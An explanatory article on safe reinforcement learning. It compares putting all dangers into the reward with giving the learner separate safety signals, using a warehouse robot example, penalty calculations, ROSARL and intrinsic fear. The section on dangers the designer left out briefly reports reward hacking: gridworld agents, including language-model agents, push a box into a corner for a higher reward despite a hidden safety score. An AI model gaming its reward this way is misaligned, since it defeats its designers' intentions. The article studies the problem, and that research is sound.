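# Putting all safety risks into the reward versus giving a reinforcement learner separate safety signals

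## Where safety information can enter a learning system

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, after each step. It adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Researchers have used the method to fly model helicopters, and New York State's tax department has used a version of it to collect debts.

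Safe reinforcement learning deals with the problem of learning by trial and error when errors are harmful. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where reasonable performance or safety constraints also matter, during learning, in later use, or both. Broadly, a designer can either express every danger in the reward, or let the reward describe the task and supply information about danger separately.

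In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) trace a similar choice to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He warned that people who cannot interfere with a machine had better be sure its purpose is the one they want. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez draw two lines of work from this warning, getting the reward function right and building an effective way to intervene, and place most safe reinforcement learning in one or the other.

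### The basic vocabulary, and a robot with two routes

Suppose a robot has to cross a warehouse to a loading bay and loses 1 point for every step. A short route takes 2 steps but passes an open stairwell, where the robot crashes on 10% of its runs. A long route takes 8 steps and never leads to a crash. A run ends when the robot arrives or crashes. Any crash happens on the second step, so the robot loses 2 points on the short route whether or not it crashes.

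The state is the robot's situation at a given moment, here its position on the floor. An action is a move it can make from there. The robot's policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Always going past the stairs is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at the start. The reward function is the rule that gives the agent a number after each step. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that the user has to define this function. The sum of the rewards is the return, and the agent learns to maximize its expected value. Many authors, including García and Fernández, also multiply later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1 so that they count for less. The robot's runs are short enough that it doesn't need one.

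With these rewards, the short route has a return of −2 and the long route has a return of −8. A robot that learns well will therefore take the short route and crash once in ten runs. The learning algorithm works correctly, but the reward function has no term for a crash, so a run that ends at the bottom of the stairs gets the same return as one that ends at the loading bay.

The robot starts without knowing any of these figures and has to learn them by exploration, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. With epsilon-greedy, a common method, it usually takes the action it currently estimates to be best, but with some small probability it takes a random one. García and Fernández (2014) point out in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* that without prior knowledge, an agent that explores at random must visit a bad state before it can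 label that state as bad. The problem is worse when dangers are rare. A robot that tries the short route ten times has about a 35% chance of seeing no crash, which would leave it with no evidence that the stairs are a problem.

### The two designs

In a reward-only design, the agent learns about danger only through the reward. For the robot, the designer would add a penalty, or negative reward, for crashing and leave the algorithm unchanged. If the penalty is large enough, the long route has the higher return and the robot learns to take it. The size needed depends on the crash probability.

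The helicopter hovering task in the 2009 Reinforcement Learning Competition put safety into the reward by giving a very large negative reward for a crash. The entry with the highest total reward won, so, as García and Fernández observe, the winner must have reduced crashes, though only indirectly.

A separate safety signal is any information about danger that reaches the learning system by a route other than the reward. The most studied version is a cost with a limit. The cost is a second number that measures harm or risk, and the limit is the largest expected total cost the designer will allow. The agent looks for the highest return among the policies that stay within the limit. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give the example of an electric car, where the cost is energy use and the battery limits how much energy the car can use before it reaches a charging station.

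If the robot's safety signal is 1 for each crash, its expected total is 0.1 per run on the short route and 0 on the long one. If the designer sets the limit at 0.01 per run, always taking the short route would exceed that limit, however many points it saves.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) developed an early design of this kind in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. They label states that are undesirable or dangerous to enter as error states, and define a policy's risk as the probability of entering one. The user sets a threshold, and the learner must find a good policy whose risk stays below it.

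One advantage of constrained methods is that the designer can set a limit in crashes per run or in units of energy, without deciding how many points a crash is worth. But García and Fernández count choosing the limit among the main drawbacks of these methods, because a poor choice makes the agent take too many risks or be too cautious.

Separate safety signals can take forms other than costs. A supervisor can advise the robot to take a longer route, or a component outside the policy, called a shield, can check each proposed move and replace the unsafe ones.

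### Source, route and use

Safety information has a source, a route and a use, which are easy to confuse. The source is where the information comes from, such as the designer, a sensor or a person watching. The route is the form in which it arrives, such as a reward or a cost. The use is what the system does with it, which may be to shape learning, to restrict behaviour directly, or only to keep a record. Knowing one of these usually tells you little about the others, as some variations on the robot example show.

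| Set-up | Source | Route | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer charges points for entering the squares next to the stairs | Designer | Reward | Shapes learning |
| A bump sensor takes points off the reward after a crash | Sensor | Reward | Shapes learning |
| A supervisor presses a button that takes points off the reward | Human | Reward | Shapes learning |
| A bump sensor adds 1 to a cost that has a limit | Sensor | Cost | Shapes learning |
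| A supervisor tells the robot which way to turn | Human | Advice | Shapes learning, and restricts behaviour if the robot must obey |
| A gate refuses any command to move towards the stairs | Designer | Blocked action | Restricts behaviour |
| A bump sensor writes to a log that only the engineers read | Sensor | None that reaches the robot | Measures only |

The supervisor's button changes the robot's reward and doesn't give it a separate safety signal. This case is the most likely to mislead because a person is watching and judging the robot, but the robot receives that judgement only as points, like any other part of its reward. Suppose the supervisor takes off 5 points whenever the robot sets out on the short route, intending to forbid it. The return for that route falls from −2 to −7, which is still higher than −8, so the robot keeps walking past the stairs.

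Real systems have used both routes together. García and Fernández describe an interface by Thomaz and Breazeal that lets a human teacher send the agent a reward between −1 and 1 at each step, as well as advice messages. The agent pauses for 1.5 seconds at the start of each cycle to wait for advice. If a message comes, the agent picks at random among the actions it recommends; otherwise it picks among those with the highest estimated value. The teacher may be responding to the same danger with both the reward and the advice, but only the advice reaches the agent as a separate signal.

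In a system by Vidal and colleagues, also in the survey, a single press of a joystick button both punishes the robot and hands control to the teacher, who drives the robot to a better position before learning resumes.

A separate safety signal may carry no better information than a penalty in the reward. If the robot's safety signal and its crash penalty both depend on the same bump sensor, both arrive only after the robot has hit the floor. García and Fernández criticize Geibel and Wysotzki's method on these grounds, because the agent has to enter error states repeatedly, crashing helicopters or bankrupting companies, before it can estimate the risk well enough to guide its actions.

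### García and Fernández's classification

In the best-known survey of the field, García and Fernández sort methods by which part of the learning process they change. Some methods change the optimality criterion, which is the quantity the agent learns to maximise. Others keep the usual criterion, expected return, and change how the agent explores.

The methods they list under the optimality criterion maximise the worst possible return, weigh return against some measure of risk, or maximise return subject to constraints, and a few use criteria from finance. The methods they list under exploration either bring in outside knowledge (a head start from earlier data, demonstrations, or advice from a teacher) or use a measure of risk to guide what the learner tries next.

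They acknowledge that the two categories overlap. An agent with a new criterion will also explore differently, so in a sense the exploration category includes the criterion category. They also concede that constrained methods might belong under exploration, because these methods still maximise the ordinary return. They place them under the criterion because they consider adding constraints enough of a change.

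A plain crash penalty changes only the numbers in the reward. It leaves the criterion and the exploration alone, so it belongs to neither family and is better seen as the starting point for both. A cost with a limit belongs with the changed criteria, and a teacher's advice with the changed exploration.

But each family also contains methods in which the agent learns about danger only through the reward. Worst-case methods are the clearest example. García and Fernández reproduce a small problem by Heger in which one policy averages 311 points but can drop to 44, while another averages 310 and never gets less (leaving out a small term common to both). An agent that maximises the average chooses the first policy and one that maximises the worst case chooses the second, though both receive the same rewards and no other signal.

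Some constrained methods also need no information beyond the reward, such as those that limit how much the return may vary from run to run. The same is true of some careful exploration methods. Gehring and Precup steer the agent towards actions whose results it can predict well, and they measure predictability by the errors in the agent's own forecasts of reward. Whether a method has a separate safety signal therefore depends on what information the agent receives, not on whether the method has a constraint or explores with care.

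The map also leaves out a difference in aim. Most methods that change the criterion are designed to produce a safe policy by the end of training, and García and Fernández note that many of them allow accidents along the way. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but much less so for a robot that has to learn in the warehouse.

### Danger as a reward below a threshold

*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, a short 2008 paper by Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, comes close to a reward-only design. They call a transition from one state to the next fatal if its reward is below a fixed threshold, so the same reward that guides learning also marks danger.

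The test case was a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. The reward rises with fuel and falls with humming, and any step with a reward below −1 counts as fatal.

Many states earn a good reward even though the controller can no longer avoid bad ones later. Under the paper's equations, a turbine at fuel level 0.8 and humming level 3 earns a reward of about 2.2, nearly twice the best policy's average. Even if the controller then cuts the fuel at every step, the next rewards are about 1.5, 0.4, −0.9 and −2.3, because the humming builds up faster than the fuel can come down.

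Hans and colleagues handle safety separately from maximising return, using a safety function and a backup policy. The safety function estimates the lowest reward the agent would receive if it took a given action and then acted safely. The backup policy takes over when the agent reaches an unfamiliar state. In one experiment, this policy was a simple controller written in advance. In another, the agent learned it from 324 steps of a teacher's run by maximising the lowest future reward instead of the sum of future rewards.

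No fatal step occurred in either experiment, and policies learned from the data averaged between 1.132 and 1.166, against an optimum of 1.166. Both experiments used a toy turbine with two state variables, and the move to a real plant was still only planned.

The design therefore defines danger only through reward, but reward is not its only source of safety information. The rewards shape what the agent learns, while the safety function and backup policy restrict what it does. The backup policy brings in knowledge from an engineer or a teacher, so García and Fernández classify the paper under teacher advice.

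With the warehouse robot's original rewards, no threshold could help, because a step into the stairwell scores −1 like every other step. If a crash scores −11 and the threshold is −10, a safety function that has learned this will rule out the short route altogether. Hans and colleagues count an action as fatal if it has any chance of a fatal result, so the route would be ruled out even if the robot crashed only once in a million runs. At that crash rate, an agent that only maximises its return would still take the short route, because it would lose about 3 points on average there and 8 on the long route.

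### The reward hypothesis

The reward-only design rests on the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's 2004 claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. If he is right, being safe is a goal like any other, and some reward function expresses it.

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made a related case in 2021, called "reward is enough". *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), an opposing reply, quotes their view that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and risk aversion. Silver and his colleagues regarded methods that use several objectives or treat risk specially as answers to special cases, and preferred the general method of maximising one cumulative reward.

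According to *Reinforcement Learning*, whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) aim to specify the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, and say at the start that the answer will not be a simple yes or no. They also separate two cases. In the first, the goals belong to the agent that maximises reward. In the second, they belong to a designer who wants a separate agent to pursue them. The warehouse is an example of the second case, because the owner cares about the stairs and the robot has only its points to go by.

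## How large a penalty must be

The reward-only design is most likely to work when the designer already knows which states are unsafe and only has to choose the size of the penalty. This is the case for the warehouse robot once its designer decides to penalize it for falling down the stairs. Dangers that nobody listed are a separate and harder problem.

### The arithmetic of a crash penalty

If the penalty for a crash is p, the short route has an expected return of −2 − 0.1p, because the robot loses 2 points for its steps and crashes on 10% of its runs. The long route has a return of −8, so it has the higher expected return only if p is more than 60. That figure is the 6 steps the short route saves, divided by the 0.1 it adds to the probability of a crash.

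If the short route led to a crash on only 1% of runs, the penalty would have to exceed 600. If it led to a crash once in a million runs, the penalty would have to exceed 6 million. A safer staircase needs a bigger penalty because the robot multiplies the penalty by the probability of a crash, and the result must still outweigh the 6 steps that the short route saves.

In general, a safer policy beats a riskier one when

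penalty > (what the riskier policy gains on the task) ÷ (how much it adds to the probability of harm).

The penalty must be large enough to make the safe policy score higher than every riskier one, and the most dangerous policy doesn't always require the largest penalty. Suppose the warehouse also has a middle route that takes 7 steps and leads to a crash on 0.5% of runs. It saves only 1 step compared with the long route, but the penalty must exceed 1 / 0.005 = 200 to make the long route score higher. With a penalty of 100, the short route returns −12, the long route −8 and the middle route −7.5, so the robot avoids the stairs but takes the middle route, which still carries a small risk of a crash.

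All this assumes that the designer wants as few crashes as possible, however many extra steps that takes. A designer who would accept one crash to save 30 steps should set the crash penalty at 30, and the robot would then be right to take the short route. The required crash penalty also depends on the rest of the reward. If the designer doubles the per-step penalty to hurry the robot, the required crash penalty rises from 60 to 120, although nothing about the stairs has changed.

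### The cost of a very large penalty

A penalty that is too small fails, but an enormous one causes problems while the robot is still learning. It would not be a problem for a robot that already knew the best policy, because the long route returns −8 whether the penalty for a crash is 61 points or 6 million.

Suppose the robot keeps an estimate of each route's return, starting at 0, and after every run moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the result. On its first trip along the long route, it makes a random exploratory move and falls down the stairs. With a penalty of 600, the estimate for the long route drops to about −60, and the robot then needs 38 safe trips to bring it back to within a point of −8, the return from a safe trip. With a penalty of 6,000, the estimate drops to about −600 and the robot needs 61 safe trips. While the estimate is so low, the robot may take the long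 route only when it explores.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues warn in *Safe Value Functions* (2021) that arbitrarily large penalties can cause poor exploration and numerical problems. They suggest that the best penalty in practice is probably the smallest one that is large enough.

Researchers still experiment with the size of the penalty. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes among its comparison methods two versions of the same penalised learner, one that loses 1 point for each step into an unsafe state and one that loses 1,000. For a simulated quadrotor, the penalised learner started from a policy that could already follow a flight path, partly to avoid poor early exploration.

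### ROSARL: one penalty for every task

In *ROSARL* (short for "reward-only safe reinforcement learning"), Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) propose that the agent should work out the penalty itself. The project began with a 2023 paper, and the researchers conclude that a single reward is enough to solve tasks safely.

They argue that adding a cost doesn't save the designer any work, because the designer has to write the cost function by hand, just as they would have to choose a penalty, and both tasks get harder as the problem gets more complex. They also object that constrained methods usually set a generous limit, such as 25 units of cost, and so don't make harm as unlikely as possible. They would rather keep a single reward and find the right size for the penalty in it.

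The Minmax penalty is the smallest penalty that gives every optimal policy the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state, whatever the rewards for the task. That probability may still be above zero. A designer who used this penalty could change the robot's task without adjusting the penalty for a crash.

The penalty depends on two properties of the environment:

- The diameter, D, is the largest expected number of steps that any policy takes to finish, counting only policies that are certain to finish eventually.
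- The controllability, C, measures how much the choice of policy matters for safety. In the proof it serves as the smallest difference between two policies in the probability of ending safely, with each pair compared in the state where they differ most.

If R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest rewards the task can give in one step, the 2023 formula is

Minmax penalty = the lower of R_MIN and (R_MIN − R_MAX) × D ÷ C.

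The formula gives a reward, normally negative, that replaces the usual reward when the agent enters an unsafe state. It repeats the robot's calculation using worst-case values. The reward range times D is the most that one policy could gain over another on the task, and C is the smallest reduction in risk that might have to be weighed against that gain.

For a robot that can only choose between the two original routes, D is 8 and C is 0.1. If the task rewards can lie anywhere between −1 and 0, the formula gives a crash reward of −80. The direct calculation gives −61, which is the usual −1 for the step minus the penalty of 60. The formula's value is lower because it covers every task with rewards in that range. In one such task, each step gives a reward of 0 on the short route and −1 on the long route, so the crash reward has to be below −80.

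This works only if the range of rewards includes zero. The robot's actual task gives −1 at every step, so R_MIN and R_MAX are both −1, their difference is 0, and the formula gives a Minmax penalty of −1. A crash reward slightly below that would leave the robot on the stairs. The proof fails here because it treats R_MAX × D as the most any policy can earn, but when every reward is negative, a shorter run earns more. The designer can always fix this by widening the range to include zero.

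### Two problems with the theorem

According to the first half of the 2023 theorem, any reward below the Minmax penalty at the unsafe states makes the optimal policy safe for all task rewards. This gives the right answer for the robot when the range is widened to include zero.

The second half of the claim, that any reward above the Minmax penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for all task rewards, is too strong. A crash reward of −70 is above −80, yet it is enough to send the robot the long way round. In a warehouse where the route past the stairs is also the slower one, the robot would avoid it with no penalty at all. The claim can hold only in a weaker form, which is that a smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for *some* task reward. This weaker form is enough to show that the Minmax penalty is the smallest one that works for every task.

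Controllability causes a different problem. Suppose the warehouse has a second safe route that takes 9 steps. Neither safe route carries any risk of a crash, so the smallest difference in risk between policies is 0 and the formula divides by zero.

This case occurs in the researchers' own test problem, a short chain of states in which one parameter controls how random the moves are. When the parameter is 0.5, two different policies are equally safe, and the researchers leave that value out of their plot because controllability is 0. Yet they also say controllability is 1 in any deterministic environment where a safe goal can be reached, which can be true only if ties between equally safe policies don't count.

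Excluding ties fixes most of the definition and returns the robot's controllability to 0.1. The definition must also exclude policies that choose at random. A robot that takes the stairs on 50% of its runs is almost exactly as safe as one that takes them on 50.01%, so including such policies would allow the smallest difference to be arbitrarily close to zero. Excluding them loses little, because an agent that only maximises its return never needs to choose at random.

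By 2024, Nangue Tasse and colleagues had revised the theory to place the Minmax penalty between a lower and an upper bound. They also proved that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case as environments grow. Even with a complete list of unsafe states, the exact penalty may therefore be impractical to compute.

### Learning the penalty

The diameter and the controllability both depend on every policy the agent might follow, so the researchers estimate the penalty during training instead. As the agent learns its task, it tracks the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state, where a state's value is the return the agent expects from there on. The penalty is the lowest value minus the highest, or the lowest reward seen so far if that is lower. Each time the agent enters an unsafe state, the training program replaces the reward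 with the current penalty.

They use the gap between the agent's highest and lowest value estimates to approximate the reward range times D. They take the remaining term, C, to be 1 in a deterministic environment. In a random one, they expect accidents to lower the agent's value estimates and so increase the penalty. Because the rule uses the most extreme values the agent has ever estimated, the penalty can never shrink, so an early error that makes it too large is permanent.

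This rule gives the warehouse robot too small a penalty. The lowest value the robot can settle on is about −8, for a position with the whole long route still ahead, and the highest is 0, so the crash reward falls no lower than about −8. The short route then returns about −2.7, and the robot keeps taking it. Accidents don't correct the penalty, because a crash that scores −8 can pull the estimate for the square beside the stairs down towards −8 but not below it. The penalty is too small because the rule leaves out the division by C, which makes a tenfold difference in this warehouse.

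The shortcut also depends on a detector for unsafe states, which somebody has to build, just as they would for a constrained method.

In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, the project's latest version, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) keep essentially the same rule and use the difference between the highest and lowest estimated values as the penalty. They point out that this works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune. In their experiments, agents using it learned safe policies in complex simulated control tasks. The warehouse calculation also applies to this version, so those results don't guarantee safety.

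### What the experiments found

The simplest experiment in ROSARL (2023) uses a small grid with a goal, a wall and one square of lava. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for each step. A random action replaces the agent's chosen one on a quarter of its moves. The researchers tried lava rewards between −5 and 0, running a standard learning algorithm for 10,000 episodes and averaging the results over 70 runs.

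As expected from the arithmetic, small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The penalty the agent learned balanced safety and learning speed well. When the researchers varied the randomness, the agent learned a larger penalty in the more random grids and took longer, safer paths. It still fell into the lava more often in those grids, which was unavoidable because it started right next to the lava.

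The main experiment uses Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. A simple robot must reach a goal on a flat surface without touching hazards. It earns reward for moving towards the goal and for reaching it. The researchers changed the task so that touching a hazard ends the run with a reward of −1. They added their learned penalty to TRPO, a common learning algorithm, and compared the result with plain TRPO and two constrained methods whose cost limit was set to 0.

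The three comparison methods earned high returns but failed fairly often. They had learned to rush for the goal and often hit something on the way. The version with the learned penalty earned lower returns but failed far less often, and its paths suggest that it could still complete the task.

That is good evidence that the size of a penalty can make a large difference in practice. It is weaker evidence that a penalty in the reward is better than a separate cost, partly because the modified task suits the method, whose theory covers only unsafe states that end the run. In the original task, where the robot can touch a hazard and carry on, the learned penalty still led to safer exploration than the other methods, but the robot struggled to earn reward while avoiding hazards.

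The number of runs is also uncertain. The paper reports 10 for the main experiment, but the instructions for the code geraudnt posted as *rosarl* list only three random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in each run.

The researchers used a third task, with a single large hazard between the robot and its goal, to test the effect of noise. They replaced none, a quarter or half of the robot's actions with random ones and averaged the results over 5 runs. The failure rate and the returns hardly changed, which they take to mean that the method copes well with noise when the hazards are simple.

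They also acknowledge that their theory treats every unsafe state as equally bad, although, in their example, breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby. This matters most when an agent has to choose between dangers. If one route carries a 2% risk of scratching a crate and another a 1% risk of injuring a person, an agent with the same very large penalty for both would choose the second, because it minimises the total probability of harm. The researchers suggest giving different harms different weights, but then someone has to decide how many scratched crates are as bad as one injury.

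### When a finite penalty is enough

Massiani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that is simply penalized for failing will arrive at the best policy among those that never fail, provided the penalty is above some finite threshold.

Their proof divides states into those from which the agent can avoid failure forever, which they call the viability kernel, and those from which it can't. An agent outside the kernel may still earn a good reward for a while, as with the humming gas turbine, but it will eventually fail whatever it does.

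A larger penalty therefore lowers the value of every doomed state, and the designer can make those values as low as necessary. It doesn't lower the value of the viable states, because an agent that stays among them never incurs the penalty. For every penalty above some threshold, any move out of the kernel is worse than any move that stays inside, so every optimal policy for the penalised problem is safe and is also optimal among the safe policies.

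For an agent that moves in separate steps, a sufficient threshold is

p* = [R_doomed × (1 − γ^(T+1)) ÷ (1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in) ÷ γ − V_low] ÷ γ^T.

Here γ is the discount factor and T is the longest time a doomed agent can go before it fails. R_doomed is the highest reward available in a doomed state, R_out is the highest reward for a move that ends outside the kernel, and R_in is the lowest reward for a move that ends inside it. V_low is the lowest value of any viable state. The threshold rises when dangerous behavior can earn high rewards or when staying safe can mean accepting low ones.

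The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also assumes that the agent starts in a viable state, that rewards are bounded, that later rewards are discounted, and that once failure is unavoidable, it happens within a bounded time. The short route past the stairs violates the first assumption because the same move only sometimes leads to a crash.

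In a deterministic warehouse, each route would either always lead to a crash or never do so. Calculating the penalty would then no longer involve dividing by a small difference in risk, which is what made the robot's penalty so large. But a long delay before failure can also make a large penalty necessary, because discounting weakens it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty that arrives 10 steps after the point of no return counts for about a third of its full size. After 50 steps it counts for about 1/194, and after 100 steps for less than 1/37,000.

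Massiani and colleagues illustrate the effect with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but gains 1 point per unit of time while it falls. In their standard setting, their formula gives a minimum penalty of about 4.4 when the fall lasts 1 unit of time, and about 295 when it lasts 5. They recommend penalising the earlier of two linked bad events, so it would be better to penalise this robot for going over the edge than for hitting the floor.

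Making the agent more far-sighted lowers the minimum penalty only up to a point. If the shelf robot's time horizon is 0.2 units and the fall lasts 1 unit, the formula gives a minimum penalty of about 59. The minimum drops to 4.4 at a horizon of 1, but rises to about 5.4 at a horizon of 10 because the robot also gives more weight to the points it will lose by staying on the shelf.

A second example shows that the penalty needed depends on the rest of the reward. A simulated satellite must settle at a balance point, and it fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. If it earns reward only at the balance point, any penalty above zero is enough.

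But designers often reward partial progress to give the agent more to learn from. When the satellite earns 1 point at each step for being roughly the right distance out, regardless of its speed, the penalty has to be about 111, because the satellite can collect points while already moving too fast to avoid crashing. When it instead loses points for high speed and for using its thruster, the penalty has to be about 136. A crash penalty that was large enough can therefore become too small when designers change the reward to make the task easier to learn.

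*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) uses a similar calculation in a method that also has a separate cost signal. The agent learns from recorded data and uses the range of rewards and the number of steps to failure to calculate how far it must lower its estimates for unsafe actions. Without this correction, an unsafe action with a high reward could still look attractive despite the cost signal.

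Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to environments with random disturbances, provided there are states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the disturbance. If there are none, they suggest limiting the risk of failure instead of requiring it to be zero, and they expect penalties to make the resulting policies worse. Their theorem applies only when the required risk is zero, and limits that allow some risk raise separate difficulties.

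*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) also tries to handle disturbances through the reward alone. It combines penalties with entropy regularisation, a bonus for keeping the choice of action somewhat random. An agent that acts partly at random does best in states where many of its actions are safe, and these states leave it some room for error. The method was more resilient to disturbances in experiments, but the link between the bonus and robustness needs more theoretical work.

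Modern agents usually estimate values with a neural network instead of storing a separate number for each state. When training lowers the network's estimate for a doomed state, it may also change the estimates for nearby safe states. The proof depends on the penalty not changing those estimates. Massiani and colleagues therefore leave open whether any finite penalty makes such an agent both safe and as good at its task as the limit on failure allows.

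## Why an informative reward is hard to design

The penalty-size calculations assumed a list of unsafe states and, mostly, an agent that had finished learning. Without those assumptions, a reward has to be both correct and informative, which are separate standards. It is correct if every policy that maximises it is safe, and informative if an agent can learn such a policy from it in a reasonable time and with tolerable harm along the way.

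Suppose a robot patrols a warehouse at night, and any route will do as long as it keeps away from the stairs. The designer gives the robot 0 points for every step and takes off 1,000 if it falls. Each time the robot passes the stairs, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling. This reward is correct, because only routes that avoid the stairs achieve the highest expected return, which is 0. But until the robot falls, every step on every route earns the same 0 points, so the robot can't learn from the reward to avoid the stairs. After 5,000 trips past the stairs, there is a 61% chance that it has never fallen.

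A reward can also be informative but incorrect. With the original warehouse reward of −1 per step, a robot quickly learns which route is shorter, but that route goes past the stairs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a study of automated methods for writing rewards, describes a trade-off between informativeness and correctness. Rewards that are easy to optimise may fit the designer's intentions badly, while a reward that fits them well, such as a single point for finishing the task, can be too sparse to learn from.

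### Dangers the designer left out

A designer can only penalise the dangers they think of. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to list every possible accident. Damage that the reward leaves out doesn't change the agent's return, so the agent will accept major damage of that kind for even a tiny gain on the task.

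*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test problems built at DeepMind. Each problem has a reward, which the agent receives, and a performance score, which measures what the designers want and which the agent never sees. Several of the problems are designed around the gap between the two. In one, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal, but a box blocks the direct path. Pushing the box straight down leaves it in a corner, where the agent can't move it back, and lowers the performance score by 10. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), this quick route earns a reward of 45 and a performance score of 35, while a slightly longer route that pushes the box sideways earns 43 on both.

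Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. Both earned high rewards and ignored what happened to the box. This was unsurprising because neither algorithm had any information about the hidden score. The researchers acknowledge that the test can seem unfair, but reply that real designers will make similar omissions. They also point out that an agent that copes badly with a changed environment loses reward and so has an incentive to improve, whereas an agent with a faulty reward has no incentive to correct it.

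*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language model agents in the same gridworlds. In the box problem, the agents averaged a reward of 32.3 and a hidden score of 22.8. The gap is close to the full 10 points, which suggests that they pushed the box into the corner on almost every run, even though language models already have general knowledge about boxes and corners.

Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising change in general, so that the designer would not have to list every object the robot should leave intact. A penalty for any difference from the starting state would make the robot resist changes that people make. The designer could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already holding a heavy box. Penalising the robot's influence over its surroundings could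 lead it to destroy a vase now, because it would then no longer have the option of breaking the vase later. Leike and colleagues add that an agent might complete its task and then undo the effects to match what inaction would have produced.

### Penalties that come too late

Even when the designer has thought of a danger, the agent learns nothing from a penalty for the harm until the harm has happened. Another of the gridworlds is an island, where a robot that isn't waterproof has to reach a goal without touching the water. The reward is correct, and both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but they stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. The program also supplied the distance to the nearest water as a separate signal, but neither algorithm could use it.

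More complex simulations produced many more accidents. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) report that a standard agent of the time made about a million catastrophic mistakes during training, such as jumping off a cliff. Such mistakes are tolerable in a video game, but where a single accident is final, the agent can't learn from it.

A penalty only slightly above the minimum can also lead to more accidents before the robot learns which route is better. For the warehouse robot, a crash penalty of 66 is just large enough to favour the long route, which returns −8 on average, over the short route, which returns −8.6. But each trip on the short route returns −68 if the robot crashes and −2 if it doesn't. The robot would need about 4,400 trips, and about 440 crashes, before its average for the short route was typically within 0.3 points of the true figure. With a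 penalty of 600, about 44 trips and 4 crashes would give equally clear evidence. So the smallest sufficient penalty, which Massiani and colleagues recommend for good reasons, may not cause the least harm during learning.

### Forgetting

An agent that estimates values with a neural network may forget a danger it has learned about, because training on safe states can also change its estimates for dangerous ones. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues showed that such agents learn to avoid a catastrophe, stop encountering it, forget about it and then repeat it.

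A deep Q-network, or DQN, uses a neural network to estimate the return from each action and trains it on a store of recent experience. As the agent gets better at avoiding accidents, they make up a smaller and smaller share of that store, until none are left. A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because the agent is no longer training on any example that contains it.

Their simplest test is a game called Adventure Seeker. The player stands on a slope and earns more points the higher it stands, but falls if it goes past either end. It can solve the game by going up when below a certain height and down when above it. The DQN quickly learned to stay on the slope, but with more training it began always moving up and fell off the top. The rewards encourage this mistake because a higher position earns more everywhere on the slope.

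The remedy, which they call intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. After each catastrophe, the program puts the last few states before it into a danger store and the earlier states of that run into a safe store. It trains the second network on equal numbers from each. Because catastrophes are rare, the danger store can keep all of them. The DQN then learns from a modified target:

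target = reward + estimated value of the next state − λ × F(next state).

F is the second network's danger score, between 0 and 1, and λ is its weight. The agent therefore loses value for approaching a catastrophe as well as for reaching one, even long after its last accident.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, some agents survived for millions of steps and others kept failing when the danger store held only the last 5 moves before a failure. For the failing agents, the danger score rose only when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore extended this window to 20 moves.

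The results on Atari games were mixed. In Asteroids, the agents with intrinsic fear earned more points and lost fewer lives than the plain DQN. In Seaquest, they also earned more points but lost lives about as often as the DQN, perhaps because they had learned to trade lives for points.

Forgetting may not explain the whole problem. Lipton and colleagues also trained the plain DQN more often on past catastrophes, which should have kept it from forgetting them, but this did no better than the ordinary method. They conclude that the agent needs the idea of a danger zone around the catastrophe. If so, part of the benefit comes from an earlier warning and not only from better memory.

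The fear penalty provably reduces average reward only slightly if the best policy seldom enters the danger zone. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an accurate danger score, the agent's average reward is at most λε below the best policy's, where λ is the weight on the penalty and ε is the share of time that the best policy spends in the zone. In Adventure Seeker λ was 40, so the bound is below 1, the largest possible loss, only if the best policy spends less than 2.5% of its time there.

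The method also needs someone or something to label catastrophes after they happen. Those labels are a separate safety signal, even though the program turns them into a penalty before the agent learns from them. The agent still has to experience some catastrophes before the second network has any examples to train on.

### Hints that change the task

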